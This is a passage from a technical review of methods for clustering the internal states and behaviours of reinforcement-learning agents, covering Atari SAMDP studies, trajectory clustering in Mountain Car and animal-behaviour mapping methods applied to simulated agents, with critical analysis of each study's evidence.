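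Random clusters are very easy to beat, however. If each state gets one of 20 labels at random, the label changes at 95% of steps, every cluster leads to every other about equally often, and each cluster is scattered over the whole map. Almost any method that gives neighbouring states the same label will do better on all the criteria that concern space and time. Even cutting every game into 20 equal blocks of time would do well on two of them, because visits would be long and each block would always lead to the next, so the transitions would have no entropy. Yet these clusters would not depend on what the agent was doing. A harder comparison would apply the same windowed K-means to the activations of an untrained network shown the same games.

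The papers also note that the graphs contain few transitions, which suggests that the agent moves between clusters in an orderly way. But the group deleted every transition with a probability below 0.1, which alone limits each cluster to ten exits. For the workshop paper, the group had also selected its model for low entropy, so a sparse graph was almost guaranteed.

The agreement between the DQN's values and the SAMDP's values is partly built in, even though the SAMDP computes its values from rewards and transitions. Value is one of the three clustering coordinates, so the states in a cluster tend to have similar values. The SAMDP's main approximation is to replace the value of the state an agent enters with the average value of its cluster, which introduces little error if the values in the cluster are alike. Training has also pushed the DQN's estimates towards satisfying the Bellman equation.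 A clustering by value alone might therefore produce similar agreement, even if it grouped Pacman states from opposite corners of the maze just because the agent expected the same future reward in both. Value error was also one of the criteria for choosing the model.

Two further checks used the scores of whole games. For each cluster, the SAMDP gives a recommended next cluster, the one with the highest expected reward. In most clusters, the agent followed the recommendation more often in games with higher scores, and the recommendations resembled its transitions in its best games more than those in its worst. Unlike the other tests, these checks relate the clusters to the score. They don't show that the clusters correspond to behaviours, because the recommendations lead to clusters of high value, and a good value estimate predicts the score whatever else the clusters contain.

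### Stopping unpromising games

The best-known result from this work is the "eject button", an idea from shared autonomy, in which a machine hands control to a person when it is likely to fail. Zahavy and colleagues built a SAMDP from 100 training games and estimated one set of transition probabilities from the highest-scoring games and another from the lowest-scoring. They then stopped each of 60 new games as soon as the agent's moves between clusters were more probable under the low-scoring games' probabilities than under the high-scoring games'.

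Baram and colleagues give the average scores. The last column is a lower bound calculated from their figures. Scores can't be negative, so at most 293/400 of the Breakout games, for example, can have run to the end.

| Game | Average of all games | Average of games not stopped | Change | Share of games stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | +36% | at least 27% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | +20% | at least 17% |
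| Pacman | 230 | 241 | +4.7% | at least 5% |

The agent played no better, although the papers describe this as a performance gain. The second average is higher because it leaves out the games that the method stopped. If an agent scores 100, 300 and 500 in three games, its average is 300, and dropping the worst game raises this to 400 without changing the policy. The true share of stopped games is probably well above the minimum. For instance, if the stopped Breakout games would have averaged 150 points, the method must have stopped about 26 of the 60.

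The experiment is a worthwhile test of whether moves between clusters help to predict the final score. Stopping games at random would leave the expected average unchanged, so a rise of 36% suggests that they do, at least in Breakout. The Pacman difference is small enough that chance could explain it. The experiment doesn't compare the clusters with a simpler rule, such as stopping games when the DQN's value estimate falls too low or when the score lags behind the usual score at that point. Such a rule might have done just as well. To show that an eject button improves performance, someone would also have to take over the stopped games and count the scores they reached.

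Baram and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, which is that the skills depend on how the states were grouped and so are "impaired by the artifacts of the clustering method". They planned to try spectral clustering, which might follow the shape of the data better. That would not have corrected the artefacts of t-SNE, which can exaggerate or hide groups before clustering starts.

### Building the clusters into training

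Few researchers continued this line of work directly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists only three works under latent space visualisation, and two of them are the 2016 papers. One obstacle is that two agents' activations can't share a map, because unit 40 in one network doesn't correspond to unit 40 in another. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) avoided this problem by mapping the contents of the game console's memory, which have the same meaning for every agent playing the same game. Researchers can use the resulting map to compare where agents go in the game, but it no longer shows how the agents' networks represent the game.

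*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Vector Quantized Encoding* (2022) instead has the network cluster its own states as it learns. It uses vector quantisation, which replaces each list of features with the nearest entry in a short learned list of codes. States that share a code form a cluster. The paper cites the 2016 work for the idea that states with similar meanings end up close together in a trained agent's feature space.

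Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, developed this into a module that both reduces dimensions and assigns clusters. They tested it on Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically. An agent can't succeed in these games by memorising one route, so a cluster that covers many levels is better evidence of a general pattern than the Pacman clusters were. They published the final version at the NeurIPS conference as *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (2025).

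The module compresses and clusters the agent's features during training, whereas the Atari studies examined agents that had already been trained. To study an existing agent with this method, an analyst would have to train a new one with the module in it, and the new agent might behave differently.

"Semantic" clustering means that the network groups game images by meaning rather than by superficial resemblance. Zhang and colleagues regard this as an inherent capacity of neural networks, and conclude from their experiments that the module reveals it. They also use the clusters to study how a policy divides into a hierarchy, as the Technion group did. But a module that takes part in training could create groups as well as find them. Blocking any training signal from the module to the rest of the network would test for this, because the module could then read the features but not change them,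 and any clear groups that remained could not have come from it.

One stated motive for the module was to avoid the extensive manual annotation that earlier methods needed. Another was to avoid the instability of t-SNE, which can give a different layout on each run. A trained network always maps the same game image to the same place, but a second agent trained from scratch on the same game might still produce different clusters.

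## A case study of trajectory clustering in Mountain Car

Mountain Car has only two state variables, so an analyst can plot whole trajectories in two dimensions, colour them by cluster and see what the car does in each cluster. Remman and Lekkas chose the task partly for this reason. Its rules are also short enough that a reader can check some of the conclusions by arithmetic. To their knowledge, nobody had previously clustered trajectories in a reinforcement-learning policy's internal activations.

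### The agent and its recorded episodes

At each step the agent chooses a push a between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right). According to Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, the official description of the task, the car's position x and velocity v then change to

v′ = v + 0.0015a − 0.0025 cos(3x) and x′ = x + v′,

and the episode ends once x reaches 0.45. The standard reward is 100 for reaching the goal, minus a small penalty for strong pushes, which encourages gentle driving. Remman and Lekkas replaced the penalty with −1 per step, so a return of 17, for example, means that the car took 83 steps before the one that reached the goal.

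Remman and Lekkas trained one policy for 100,000 steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and kept the best copy saved during training. SAC normally picks actions at random around an average, but they used the average itself, so each start gives one trajectory. They ran the policy from the 100 starts on their grid and used PaCMAP to reduce the 64 activations at each step to 13 coordinates.

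### How TRACLUS groups pieces of a path

*Trajectory Clustering* (Lee, Han and Whang, 2007) introduces TRACLUS, which was designed for data such as hurricane tracks, where two long paths may share one stretch and little else. Clustering whole paths would miss the shared stretch, so TRACLUS cuts every path into straight segments and clusters those.

The algorithm cuts the path at characteristic points, where the path's behaviour changes rapidly. Starting from the last cut, it moves along the path and compares the number of bits needed to describe the stretch so far as a single straight line plus its errors with the number needed to describe the original path. It extends the stretch until the straight line needs more bits, then cuts at the previous point and starts again. About 80% of the results from this approximate method also appear in the exact solution.

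TRACLUS compares two segments by adding up three distances. Suppose the longer segment runs from (0, 0) to (10, 0) and the shorter one from (2, 1) to (5, 3).

- The perpendicular distance measures how far apart the segments are sideways. The ends of the shorter segment lie 1 and 3 away from the longer one, which gives (1² + 3²)/(1 + 3) = 2.5.
- The parallel distance measures the offset along the longer segment. The shorter segment's ends project to 2 and 5, and the closest that either comes to an end of the longer segment is 2.
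- The angle distance is the shorter segment's length times the sine of the angle between the two, here 2.

The total is 6.5. If the shorter segment ran in the opposite direction, its angle distance would be its full length, 3.6, and the total would be 8.1. A very short segment has a small angle distance whatever its direction, so it can link two groups that have little in common. Lee and colleagues found that making segments 20–30% longer generally improved the clusters.

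The grouping step applies DBSCAN to segments instead of points. Core segments have at least a minimum number of neighbours, MinLns, within the radius ε. Border segments have fewer but lie within ε of a core segment, and the rest are noise. The original algorithm also discards clusters whose segments come from too few different trajectories.

To choose ε, the analyst counts each segment's neighbours, including itself, and divides by the sum of all the counts to get a share pᵢ. The analyst then picks the ε with the lowest entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. If three segments are close together and a fourth is far away, a tiny ε leaves each segment with only itself as a neighbour, so every share is 1/4 and the entropy is 2 bits. A huge ε gives each segment four neighbours, and the entropy is again 2 bits. An ε in between gives counts of 3, 3, 3 and 1, and the entropy falls to 1.90 bits. Minimising entropy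 therefore selects the ε that makes the counts most uneven, which isn't always the ε that separates the groups best. With two separate pairs of segments, the right ε gives counts of 2, 2, 2 and 2, and the entropy stays at its maximum of 2 bits.

Remman and Lekkas set MinLns to the average number of neighbours at the chosen ε, rounded up. Lee and colleagues added 1 to 3 to the average and treated both ε and MinLns as estimates to adjust after looking at the clusters. On 570 hurricane tracks, the number of clusters fell from nine at an ε of 25 to seven at 30 and three at 35.

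### Forcing noise into clusters

With these settings, TRACLUS classified many of the Mountain Car segments as noise. Remman and Lekkas wanted every part of every trajectory to belong to a cluster, so they added their own step, which assigned each noise segment to the cluster whose n nearest segments were closest to it on average. They repeated this with the enlarged clusters until the assignments stopped changing.

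This rule produces a complete chart but gives up the main benefit of a density-based method, which is that it can leave unusual items out of the clusters. The rule has no maximum distance, so even a segment unlike any other in the record joins a cluster. Segments that join in one round can also lead others to join in the next, so a cluster may end up with members that resemble none of its core segments. The published charts give each cluster a single colour, so a reader can't tell which members were originally noise.

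### Seventeen clusters or forty-two

Clustering the 64 activations directly gave 17 clusters, and clustering the 13 PaCMAP coordinates gave 42. Several of the 17 mixed different behaviours. One contained at least three: pushing right while moving right, pushing left while moving right, and pushing left while moving left. The 42 clusters kept many of the same boundaries but divided the chart more finely. Remman and Lekkas hypothesise that PaCMAP puts the data into a form that suits TRACLUS, and say finding the reason needs further work.

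Finer clusters are likely to be less mixed, whatever method produced them. If every segment had its own cluster, hardly any would be mixed. To test PaCMAP's contribution, someone could lower ε until clustering the original activations also produced 42 clusters, then compare how often the direction of the push varies within a cluster in the two sets of clusters.

The two versions also differ in their units. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Behavioral Mode Switching Using Optimal Control* (Remman, Kristiansen and Lekkas, 2024), a later study of a simulated moon lander, notes that the axes of a PaCMAP embedding have no units. But the cutting step in TRACLUS depends on units, because doubling every coordinate usually adds a different number of bits to each of the two descriptions it compares. Some of the extra clusters may therefore reflect only where the cuts fell.

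### Two corrected episodes

Remman and Lekkas then examined four trajectories from the part of the chart where the car has barely enough energy to climb the right-hand hill directly. Two began in a cluster that the researchers interpreted as accelerating for the climb, but in one of these the car soon started pushing left and turned back. The other two began in a cluster that the researchers interpreted as a change in the direction of the push. In one of these the car went straight to the goal, while in the other it first retreated up the left slope. The researchers inferred that the policy had "misunderstood the environment" in both places, and tested this by overriding the policy's first actions from one starting point in each.

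| Start (position, velocity) | Forced actions | Return | Steps before the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.35, 0.028) | full left, one step | 17 → 22 | 83 → 78 |
| (−0.7, 0) | full right, three steps | 37 → 41 | 63 → 59 |

Each change saved about 6% of the steps. The task and the policy are both deterministic, so the forced actions must have caused the improvement. This is better evidence than a chart alone, and it shows that the policy's original choices at these two starts were not the best available.

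The rules of the task explain why. If the agent pushes right at full strength throughout, the quantity

E = v²/2 + (0.0025/3) sin(3x) − 0.0015x

stays nearly constant. The car gets past the critical point near x = 0.31 only if E is above 203 millionths. At the first start E is about 194 millionths, so a direct climb narrowly fails, and backing up at once is better than trying. A car that started 1% faster would get over the hill.

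At the second start, E is 0.000331, so the car can go straight to the goal. Pushing right at full strength on every step gets it there on step 53, for a return of 48, while the corrected episode earned only 41. Remman and Lekkas found a real fault through the cluster analysis, but fixing it recovered only 4 of at least 11 lost points. The agent lost the rest after the three steps they changed.

### A fault in the policy or in the clustering

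Remman and Lekkas explained mixed clusters in two ways. They took the mixing of several behaviours in the 17-cluster version as a weakness of clustering without PaCMAP, but when one of the 42 clusters also looked mixed, they attributed it to poor behaviour by the policy in that region. Either explanation could be right in either case, and the charts aren't enough to tell which.

Even a perfect policy would probably produce some mixed clusters here, because the best actions in two neighbouring states can be opposite. Near the energy boundary, a slightly faster car should drive up the hill and a slightly slower one should turn back. A bad policy can still be consistent. An agent that always pushed right from the valley floor would never reach the goal, but its clusters would contain only pushes to the right.

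The network's structure also suggests that the clustering is responsible for grouping opposite pushes together. The policy computes its push as a weighted sum of the 64 activations, then applies a function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. Two activation vectors that produce opposite pushes must therefore differ in a way that changes the final layer's output. If they share a cluster, then PaCMAP, the chaining of neighbours or the reassignment of noise has merged them despite that difference. This could happen whether or not either action is a mistake.

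Other work suggests that Mountain Car is hard to cluster. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) divided the task's state space into 100 small regions and grouped them into six clusters with a spectral method. The clusters often contained outliers and were less stable than those from a gridworld. This method is quite different from TRACLUS, so the result is only indirect evidence that the clustering is the problem.

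The two corrections also cover very little of the regions in question. The hypothesis was that the policy misjudges whole areas of the state space, but each test used a single starting point. The trajectory that retreated up the left slope began in the same cluster as the one that went straight to the goal. Remman and Lekkas did not report a correction for it, so it is unclear whether pushing right would have helped or ruined that episode.

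In the moon-lander study, Remman and colleagues tried a more ambitious intervention. They paired a failed episode with a successful one that began with similar activations, and calculated a series of engine firings that would bring the failed episode's activations close to those at a later point in the successful one. In two cases this turned failure into success, raising the return from −115 to 241 and from −58 to 228. Steering successful episodes towards the failed ones made them fail.

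These changes are large, but the firings also moved the spacecraft. In the first case they slowed its fall and corrected its tilt, which would help almost any controller to land. To show that the region of activations matters in itself, the researchers would need to compare these results with those from steering the spacecraft towards a safe position and speed without using the activations.

### Starts that ordinary episodes may never reach

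Gymnasium starts each ordinary episode at rest, at a position between −0.6 and −0.4, and both corrected starts lie outside this range. The grid's positions extend much further, from −1.25 to 0.5, although the track has a wall at −1.2 and the goal is at 0.45. If the 100 starts form a ten-by-ten grid that includes these limits, 20 of them are beyond the wall or past the goal. None of them is at rest, because ten evenly spaced velocities from −0.07 to 0.07 skip zero.

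Some starting states within the track are also impossible in ordinary play, such as a car at position 0.3 moving left at 0.07. A car that turned back just short of the goal and pushed left at full strength would reach 0.3 at a speed below 0.03. A cluster of such states describes what the policy would do if someone placed the car there.

The first corrected start is probably also rare. A car that starts at rest at −0.6 and pushes right passes −0.35 at a velocity of about 0.024, which is too slow to finish the climb, while a car that has backed up far enough passes the same point at more than 0.028. Only an agent that had backed up slightly too little would come close to the corrected start. The second start is more realistic, since a car might well come to rest at −0.7 while backing up. Weighting each cluster by how often ordinary episodes visit it would show which faults matter in practice.

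### Finding the faults without clusters

Remman and Lekkas acknowledge that domain knowledge alone could have revealed the poor behaviour in an environment this simple, and the energy calculation above supports this. They present clustering as a convenient supplement to such knowledge and suggest trying it next on tasks with more dimensions.

Knowledge of the task can even be enough to repair a policy that fails completely. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), the language model Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights of a Mountain Car network that never reached the goal. The model edited them in a single reply, and the network then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. The edited network implements a textbook controller. The repair needed no clustering, although it replaced a useless policy more than it diagnosed small faults in a good one.

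Intuition about the task can also be wrong. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a Mountain Car agent that failed from only 56 of 100,000 random starts. The failures were concentrated near position −0.3, although they had expected the hardest start to be at rest near the valley floor, at −0.5. This is probably because a full push to the right balances gravity at about −0.31, so a car that starts there at rest and pushes right doesn't move.

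A search based on Lin and colleagues' guess still needed only 444 tests on average to find the first failure, compared with 2,177 for random testing. A method that followed low rewards needed 96. Lin and colleagues also used separate agents to verify that every start from which the policy failed was solvable, so none of the failures were due to an impossible task. A clustering method that claims to find faults should be compared with these alternatives on the number of episodes it needs.

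### A comparison that would separate the readings

The case study does not measure how much return the policy loses in mixed clusters compared with elsewhere. He et al. measure losses without using clusters. They train a second agent on records of the first, run both from the same start, and count a fault whenever the second earns a higher return. In Mountain Car, they found an average of 3,752 faulty starts per two-hour run.

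Those starts fell into about 58 cells of a grid. The car in their version begins at rest, so the grid presumably has 100 cells, one for each narrow range of positions. If so, the second agent could beat the first from at least one start in more than half of the cells. Their agent is not the one Remman and Lekkas trained, and they count a saving of even one step as a fault. Still, if small improvements are this common, finding one at each of two chosen starts is little evidence that the clusters helped.

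Mountain Car allows a stricter version of this test. A researcher can work backwards from the goal on a fine grid to compute the approximate minimum number of steps from every state, then count how many extra steps the policy takes. The researcher should compare mixed clusters with uniform ones at a similar distance from the energy boundary, because mistakes are more likely near the boundary in either kind of cluster. More extra steps in the mixed clusters would support Remman and Lekkas's reading.

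The researcher could then train a network of the same size to imitate the near-optimal actions, and run its activations through PaCMAP and TRACLUS in the same way. If equally mixed clusters appeared in the same region, the original policy's mistakes could not explain them. Repeating the analysis without the reassigned noise segments would show whether reassigning them caused the mixing.

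## Observational studies of how agents move and act

Biologists usually have to describe animals by watching their behaviour, and they have automated much of this work. Software extracts an animal's posture from video and describes how it changes over a short window, often less than a second. The analyst then places these descriptions on a low-dimensional map or fits a statistical model to them to find recurring patterns, and names each pattern after watching clips of it. This method suits simulated agents because the simulator already records their positions and joint angles exactly.

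### Three methods from animal research

*Mapping the stereotyped behaviour of freely moving fruit flies* (Berman, Choi and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method now known as MotionMapper. PCA reduces each image of a fly to 50 numbers, and a wavelet transform measures how strongly each number oscillates at 25 frequencies. This gives 1,250 values for each moment, which t-SNE turns into a point on a two-dimensional map. The analyst smooths the map, and a watershed algorithm draws borders through the sparse areas between dense ones. Each enclosed area is a cluster, and the map of 59 male flies had 122 clusters.

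MotionMapper keeps the strength of each oscillation but discards its phase, so a steady walk gets the same description wherever in the stride the window begins. This avoids the problem that made K-means split the repeating sequence 0, 0, 3 into three clusters.

MoSeq fits an autoregressive hidden Markov model (AR-HMM) to divide an animal's movement into "syllables", such as turning or rearing up on its hind legs. It originally needed depth cameras. *Keypoint-MoSeq* (Weinreb, Pearl and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to keypoints, the body parts that tracking software marks in ordinary video, and estimates how much of a keypoint's movement is tracking error. The analyst adjusts a "stickiness" setting to get syllables of a chosen typical length, about 0.4 seconds in mice.

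VAME uses a neural network to compress each half-second window of movement into 30 numbers. Luxem, Mocellin and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying behavioral structure from deep variational embeddings of animal motion*, trained the network to reconstruct the window from those numbers and to predict the movement that follows. A hidden Markov model then groups the compressed windows into "motifs".

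A *Q&A* on the composition of behaviour (2019) describes the main trade-off between MotionMapper and MoSeq. MotionMapper can capture behaviours on very different timescales at once, but it ignores their order, which MoSeq uses to help find the boundaries between them. Researchers still use both, and *Capturing continuous, long timescale behavioral changes in Drosophila melanogaster postural data* (2025) adapted MotionMapper to tracked body parts.

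### How the VAME benchmark depends on K

To compare the methods, Luxem and colleagues asked three experts to label 20,000 video frames, about six minutes of one mouse, as walking, pausing, grooming, rearing or exploring. All three agreed on only 72% of the frames, so no method could have matched all three experts on every frame.

The comparison used three scores. Purity is the share of frames whose human label matches the most common human label in their cluster. Homogeneity is the proportion by which knowing a frame's cluster reduces uncertainty about its human label. Normalised mutual information (NMI) is based on the same reduction in uncertainty but also penalises having many clusters. The study's supplementary material, *Identifying Behavioral Structure from Deep Variational Embeddings of Animal Motion*, gives these percentages for 10 and 30 clusters.

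| Method | Purity, K = 10 | Purity, K = 30 | NMI, K = 10 | NMI, K = 30 | Homogeneity, K = 10 | Homogeneity, K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionMapper | 62.1 | 66.4 | 10.9 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 23.0 |
| AR-HMM | 68.1 | 74.0 | 18.7 | 21.8 | 26.2 | 38.0 |
| VAME | 74.2 | 79.2 | 29.7 | 26.1 | 42.0 | 51.2 |

VAME scores highest at both values of K. Between the two, its lead over the AR-HMM in NMI falls from 11.0 points to 4.3, while its lead over MotionMapper in purity grows slightly, from 12.1 points to 12.8. VAME's own results improve or worsen with more clusters, depending on the score.

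The scores move in different directions partly because they respond differently to splitting a cluster. A split can't lower purity or homogeneity, and it usually raises them, but it can lower NMI even when the clusters stay pure. Suppose five equally common behaviours are divided into K equal clusters, none of which mixes two behaviours. Purity is then 100% at any K, but NMI, in a common version that divides by the average of the two entropies, is 82% at K = 10 and 64% at K = 30. The same method can therefore look better or worse depending on which score and which K a study reports.

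The study used 50 motifs for its main results. Luxem and colleagues first fitted 100 motifs and then counted those that took up at least 1% of the time. Because the average share of 100 motifs is 1%, this rule keeps the motifs with at least average use, which will often be about half of them. Like the roughly twenty clusters in the Atari models, 50 is just a workable level of detail.

They also used the labelled frames to choose among versions of VAME before comparing it with the other methods, which probably gave VAME only a small advantage. At K = 50, the four versions with a hidden Markov model had NMI scores between 26.7% and 28.6%. Replacing that model with K-means lowered the chosen version's score from 28.6% to 23.6%, so a good part of VAME's performance comes from modelling the order of events.

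Weinreb and colleagues got a different ranking on their own recordings and two published datasets. VAME's clusters typically lasted a tenth of a second or less, and they matched human labels less well than keypoint-MoSeq's syllables did. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Weinreb and colleagues agree that the original MoSeq does badly on keypoints. They attribute this to jitter in the tracking, which keypoint-MoSeq was built to handle. In both comparisons, the researchers' own method ranked highest. Neither ranking shows which method is best for simulated agents, whose recorded positions have no tracking jitter.

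Clusters can also reveal differences that human observers miss. Luxem and colleagues compared four mice carrying mutations linked to Alzheimer's disease with four ordinary mice. Human experts could not tell the groups apart, but the groups used five of the 50 motifs at significantly different rates. The study included only eight animals, so the result needs repeating.

### A virtual rodent

Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, applied this approach to a reinforcement-learning agent. They built a simulated body from measurements of laboratory rats, with 38 controllable degrees of freedom and a camera on its head. One policy learned four tasks:

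- running along a corridor and jumping over gaps;
- collecting blue orbs in a maze;
- climbing out of a hilly bowl;
- touching an orb twice with a forepaw, 0.8 seconds apart.

The agent received no signal telling it which task it was in and had to work this out from what it saw.

The researchers described the agent's posture with 30 numbers, made up of 15 principal components of its joint angles and 15 of its joint positions. They described its movement with 30 more, which they obtained by applying a wavelet transform to those components and reducing the result with PCA. They then ran t-SNE on all 60 numbers, found clusters with the watershed method, and gave the clusters names by hand, including running, jumping, climbing, spinning and rearing.

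Merel and colleagues take the separation of behaviours on this map as validation of the 60 features. That is weak evidence, because the watershed algorithm had already divided the map into clusters before they named them, so each cluster would have occupied its own region whatever its clips showed. A stronger test would be to label clips without seeing the map, then check whether clips with the same label land together. The agent's galloping stride, at 4–5 cycles per second, matches that of real rats, although nobody trained it to imitate them. This finding doesn't depend on the map.

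The researchers then asked whether the agent used the same movements in different tasks. On plots of the first two principal components, fast features such as joint speeds and forces overlapped across tasks, while slower movements, below about five cycles per second, differed more. They concluded that the agent adapts similar movements selectively to each task. The shared body could explain some of the overlap, since the same limbs under the same gravity can only move quickly in certain ways. Training a separate agent on each task would help settle this. If their fast movements overlapped just as much, the overlap wouldn't show that a single policy was reusing what it had learned.

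### From the rodent's behaviour to its network

The network has two main parts, both recurrent. A "core" learns to predict future reward, and one to three "policy" layers produce the movements. To relate these parts to behaviour, Merel and colleagues used K-means to divide each of eight sets of behavioural measurements into 50 clusters, instead of using the named clusters. They averaged the network's activity over each cluster, then tabulated how similar the 50 activity patterns were to one another and, separately, how similar the 50 behaviours were. If the same pairs scored high in both tables, that part of the network reflected that aspect of behaviour.

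The clusters are used here for measurement and need not be real units of behaviour. The policy layers reflected fast movements more strongly than the core did, and in similar ways across tasks, while core activity differed between tasks. All the comparisons use K = 50, so the size of these effects at other settings is unknown. But the broad division fits the two parts' different training and timescales, since core units typically varied over 1–10 seconds and policy units over fractions of a second.

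During the double touch, the units also seemed to peak one after another, but sorting units by peak time produces such a sequence from almost any smooth data. For running, the researchers tested this better by sorting the units by peak time in one task and plotting their activity in the other tasks in the same order. The sequence largely remained, which sorting alone can't explain.

They also changed the network's activity during the double-touch task. One agent reached the orb with a spinning jump. Fixing 64 of the 128 units in its last policy layer at their average values disrupted the jump. Doing the same to core units usually left the jump intact, though the agent sometimes missed the orb. In another test, they overwrote a layer's activity with the average pattern recorded during a spin. This sometimes made the agent spin, depending on its posture at the time, and worked more reliably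 in layers nearer the motor output.

The induced spins are the study's best evidence that a named behaviour corresponds to something in the network, because replaying the network activity associated with the behaviour could trigger it. The silencing result is less specific, because disabling half a layer might disrupt any difficult movement. That result should be compared with the effect of silencing 64 units chosen at random.

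### Three movement states in ForageWorld

For their 2025 study, Simmons-Edler and colleagues built ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid environment where an agent has to find food and water, sleep, and survive predators. The agent sees only the 9-by-11 area around it, and its network has a recurrent layer of 512 units to store what it has seen. Every episode takes place in a new arena.

The researchers measured the agent's turning angle and step size over a moving window of seven time steps. They gave these measurements to bayesmove, a software package for tracking animals, whose Bayesian mixture method returned three movement states. They then used conditional inference trees, which repeatedly split the data by the variable that best predicts an outcome, to find what predicted changes between states. The main predictors were the agent's food level, its uncertainty about its position, the presence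 of predators and the number of cows (its food) nearby.

| State | Measured movement | What it often coincided with | Interpretation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | medium range | predators | "evasive or scanning" |
| 2 | long range | nothing singled out | none |
| 3 | short range | food and eating | none |

The method grouped the steps by movement alone, so the clustering did not create the links with predators and food. But "evasive or scanning" is a guess about what the movement is for. An evading agent should get further from the predator, while a scanning agent should bring new parts of the arena into view. The record contains enough information to measure both.

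Predators in ForageWorld tend to appear near food patches, so a simpler explanation may be that the agent moves this way around patches whether or not a predator is present. Comparing visits to similar patches with and without predators would test this. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that agents unable to harm predators moved in similar ways and survived about as long, which suggests that the agents generally defend themselves by avoidance, but doesn't show that they do so in state 1.

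State 3, the short-range state, would be just as easy to misname. Trained agents ate on about 1% of time steps and slept on 26%. A sleeping agent can't move, so many steps in this state may well be sleep. If so, "feeding" would be a poor name for it, even though eating is more common there than elsewhere.

The trees don't show that predators or hunger cause the agent to change state, although Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the changes as responses to such conditions. Consecutive windows share six of their seven steps, which also makes it harder to tell exactly when each change happens. Researchers could test the causal claim directly by saving the simulation just before a predator appears and rerunning it without the predator.

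Seven-step windows are too short to capture the most interesting behaviour in the study. At the start of an episode, the agent loops out from its starting point and back several times, covering new ground each time. Later it travels more directly between food patches it has already found. A short, straight run could belong to either behaviour, so a longer record is needed to distinguish them. In an account published in April 2026, Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that they hadn't expected such structured exploration, since nothing in the reward encourages it beyond the need to survive. They found it by plotting long trajectories and dividing them up.

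### Agents that follow an odour plume

Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes*, trained recurrent agents to find the source of a smell carried by the wind, as a flying insect does. Each agent senses only the wind's direction and speed relative to itself and the local odour strength. They divide the agent's behaviour into three "modules", tracking, recovering and lost. While tracking, the agent stays near the edge of the plume and turns left and right about equally. When lost, it turns mostly clockwise and varies its speed much more. The clockwise preference is probably an accident of training, because nothing in the task seems to favour one direction.

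The network's activity during these three modules falls into only two regimes, so clustering the activations alone might merge behaviours that look different.

The study also shows how easily a reasonable name for a behaviour can be wrong. In a steady wind the agents mostly fly upwind, but "follows the plume" describes them better than "flies upwind" because it also covers what they do when the wind changes direction. After a 45-degree change, the existing plume doesn't immediately line up with the new wind, and the agents spent much of their time flying parallel to the plume's centreline, at about 45 degrees to the wind. As with the Pong agents that tracked the opponent's paddle, the difference appeared only when the circumstances changed.

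### The objection that behaviour is continuous

All these studies give each moment at most one label. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) argues that such labels misdescribe behaviour in two ways. Movement changes gradually, so a sharp boundary between two behaviours may be artificial. An animal can also do several things at once, such as sniffing while it walks, and a single label must either leave one of them out or stand for a new category that combines them.

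Motif-based Continuous Dynamics (MCD) describes behaviour as a changing mixture of motifs. It learns these motifs, which are features φ(s, a) of a state and action, from how actions change the state. The value of an action is the weighted sum φ(s, a)ᵀu, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that value. The motifs stay fixed while the weights u change over time.

Suppose one motif adds 2 to the value of going forward and another adds 2 to the value of turning left. With all the weight on the first motif, the agent goes forward 88% of the time. This falls to 73% when the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and to 50% when they are equal. A method with two labels would have to put a boundary somewhere in this range, even though the behaviour changes gradually.

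On mouse recordings from the keypoint-MoSeq study, MCD's weights predicted human labels more accurately than three other methods did. In one clip, two motifs were active together while a mouse moved forward and sniffed. In two other clips, keypoint-MoSeq gave turning and grooming the same syllable, while MCD gave them different weights.

These results show that mixtures can preserve detail that single labels lose, but not that behaviour is continuous. A list of 64 weights can hold far more detail than one label. MCD also assumes that the weights change gradually, much as MoSeq's stickiness favours syllables of a certain length, so the smoothness of the weights comes partly from that assumption.

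Some of the paper's other results fit discrete behaviours quite well. In a maze, most motifs belonged mainly to one of three activities: seeking water, heading home or exploring. For a monkey's drawings, Wang and colleagues ran K-means on each stroke's average motif features. With K set to 19, the known number of basic strokes, the clusters matched the true categories for 90% of strokes, compared with 15% by chance.

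The best evidence for discrete labels comes from measurements that the clustering didn't use. Weinreb and colleagues fitted some mice with motion sensors on their heads and found that acceleration and head direction tended to change suddenly where keypoint-MoSeq placed a boundary. The sensors record the same movement as the camera, so this mainly shows that the boundaries aren't tracking errors. Recordings of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, are more independent evidence. Dopamine usually rose at the start of a syllable, and the pattern changed when the researchers aligned the recordings to random moments within syllables. For VAME and MotionMapper, using random moments made little difference. Keypoint-MoSeq also found no distinct syllables in artificial data that had none, so it doesn't impose them on every recording.

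Both descriptions may be right for different parts of a record. Berman and colleagues found that flies performed stereotyped actions only about half the time. A fly's position on their map would pause in one place, often for the length of a recognisable action, and then move quickly to another. They treated these quick movements as non-stereotyped behaviour. The proportion is uncertain because some of the movements may be artefacts of t-SNE. Still, it is sensible to leave the time between pauses unlabelled, which most studies of agents don't do.

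The question is easier to answer for a simulated agent, because the researcher can record the policy's action probabilities at every step. If the clusters come from posture alone, the researcher can check whether these probabilities change faster at cluster boundaries than at other times. Action probabilities are a better guide than acceleration, which also jumps whenever a foot hits the ground.

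## Experiments that change the clustering settings

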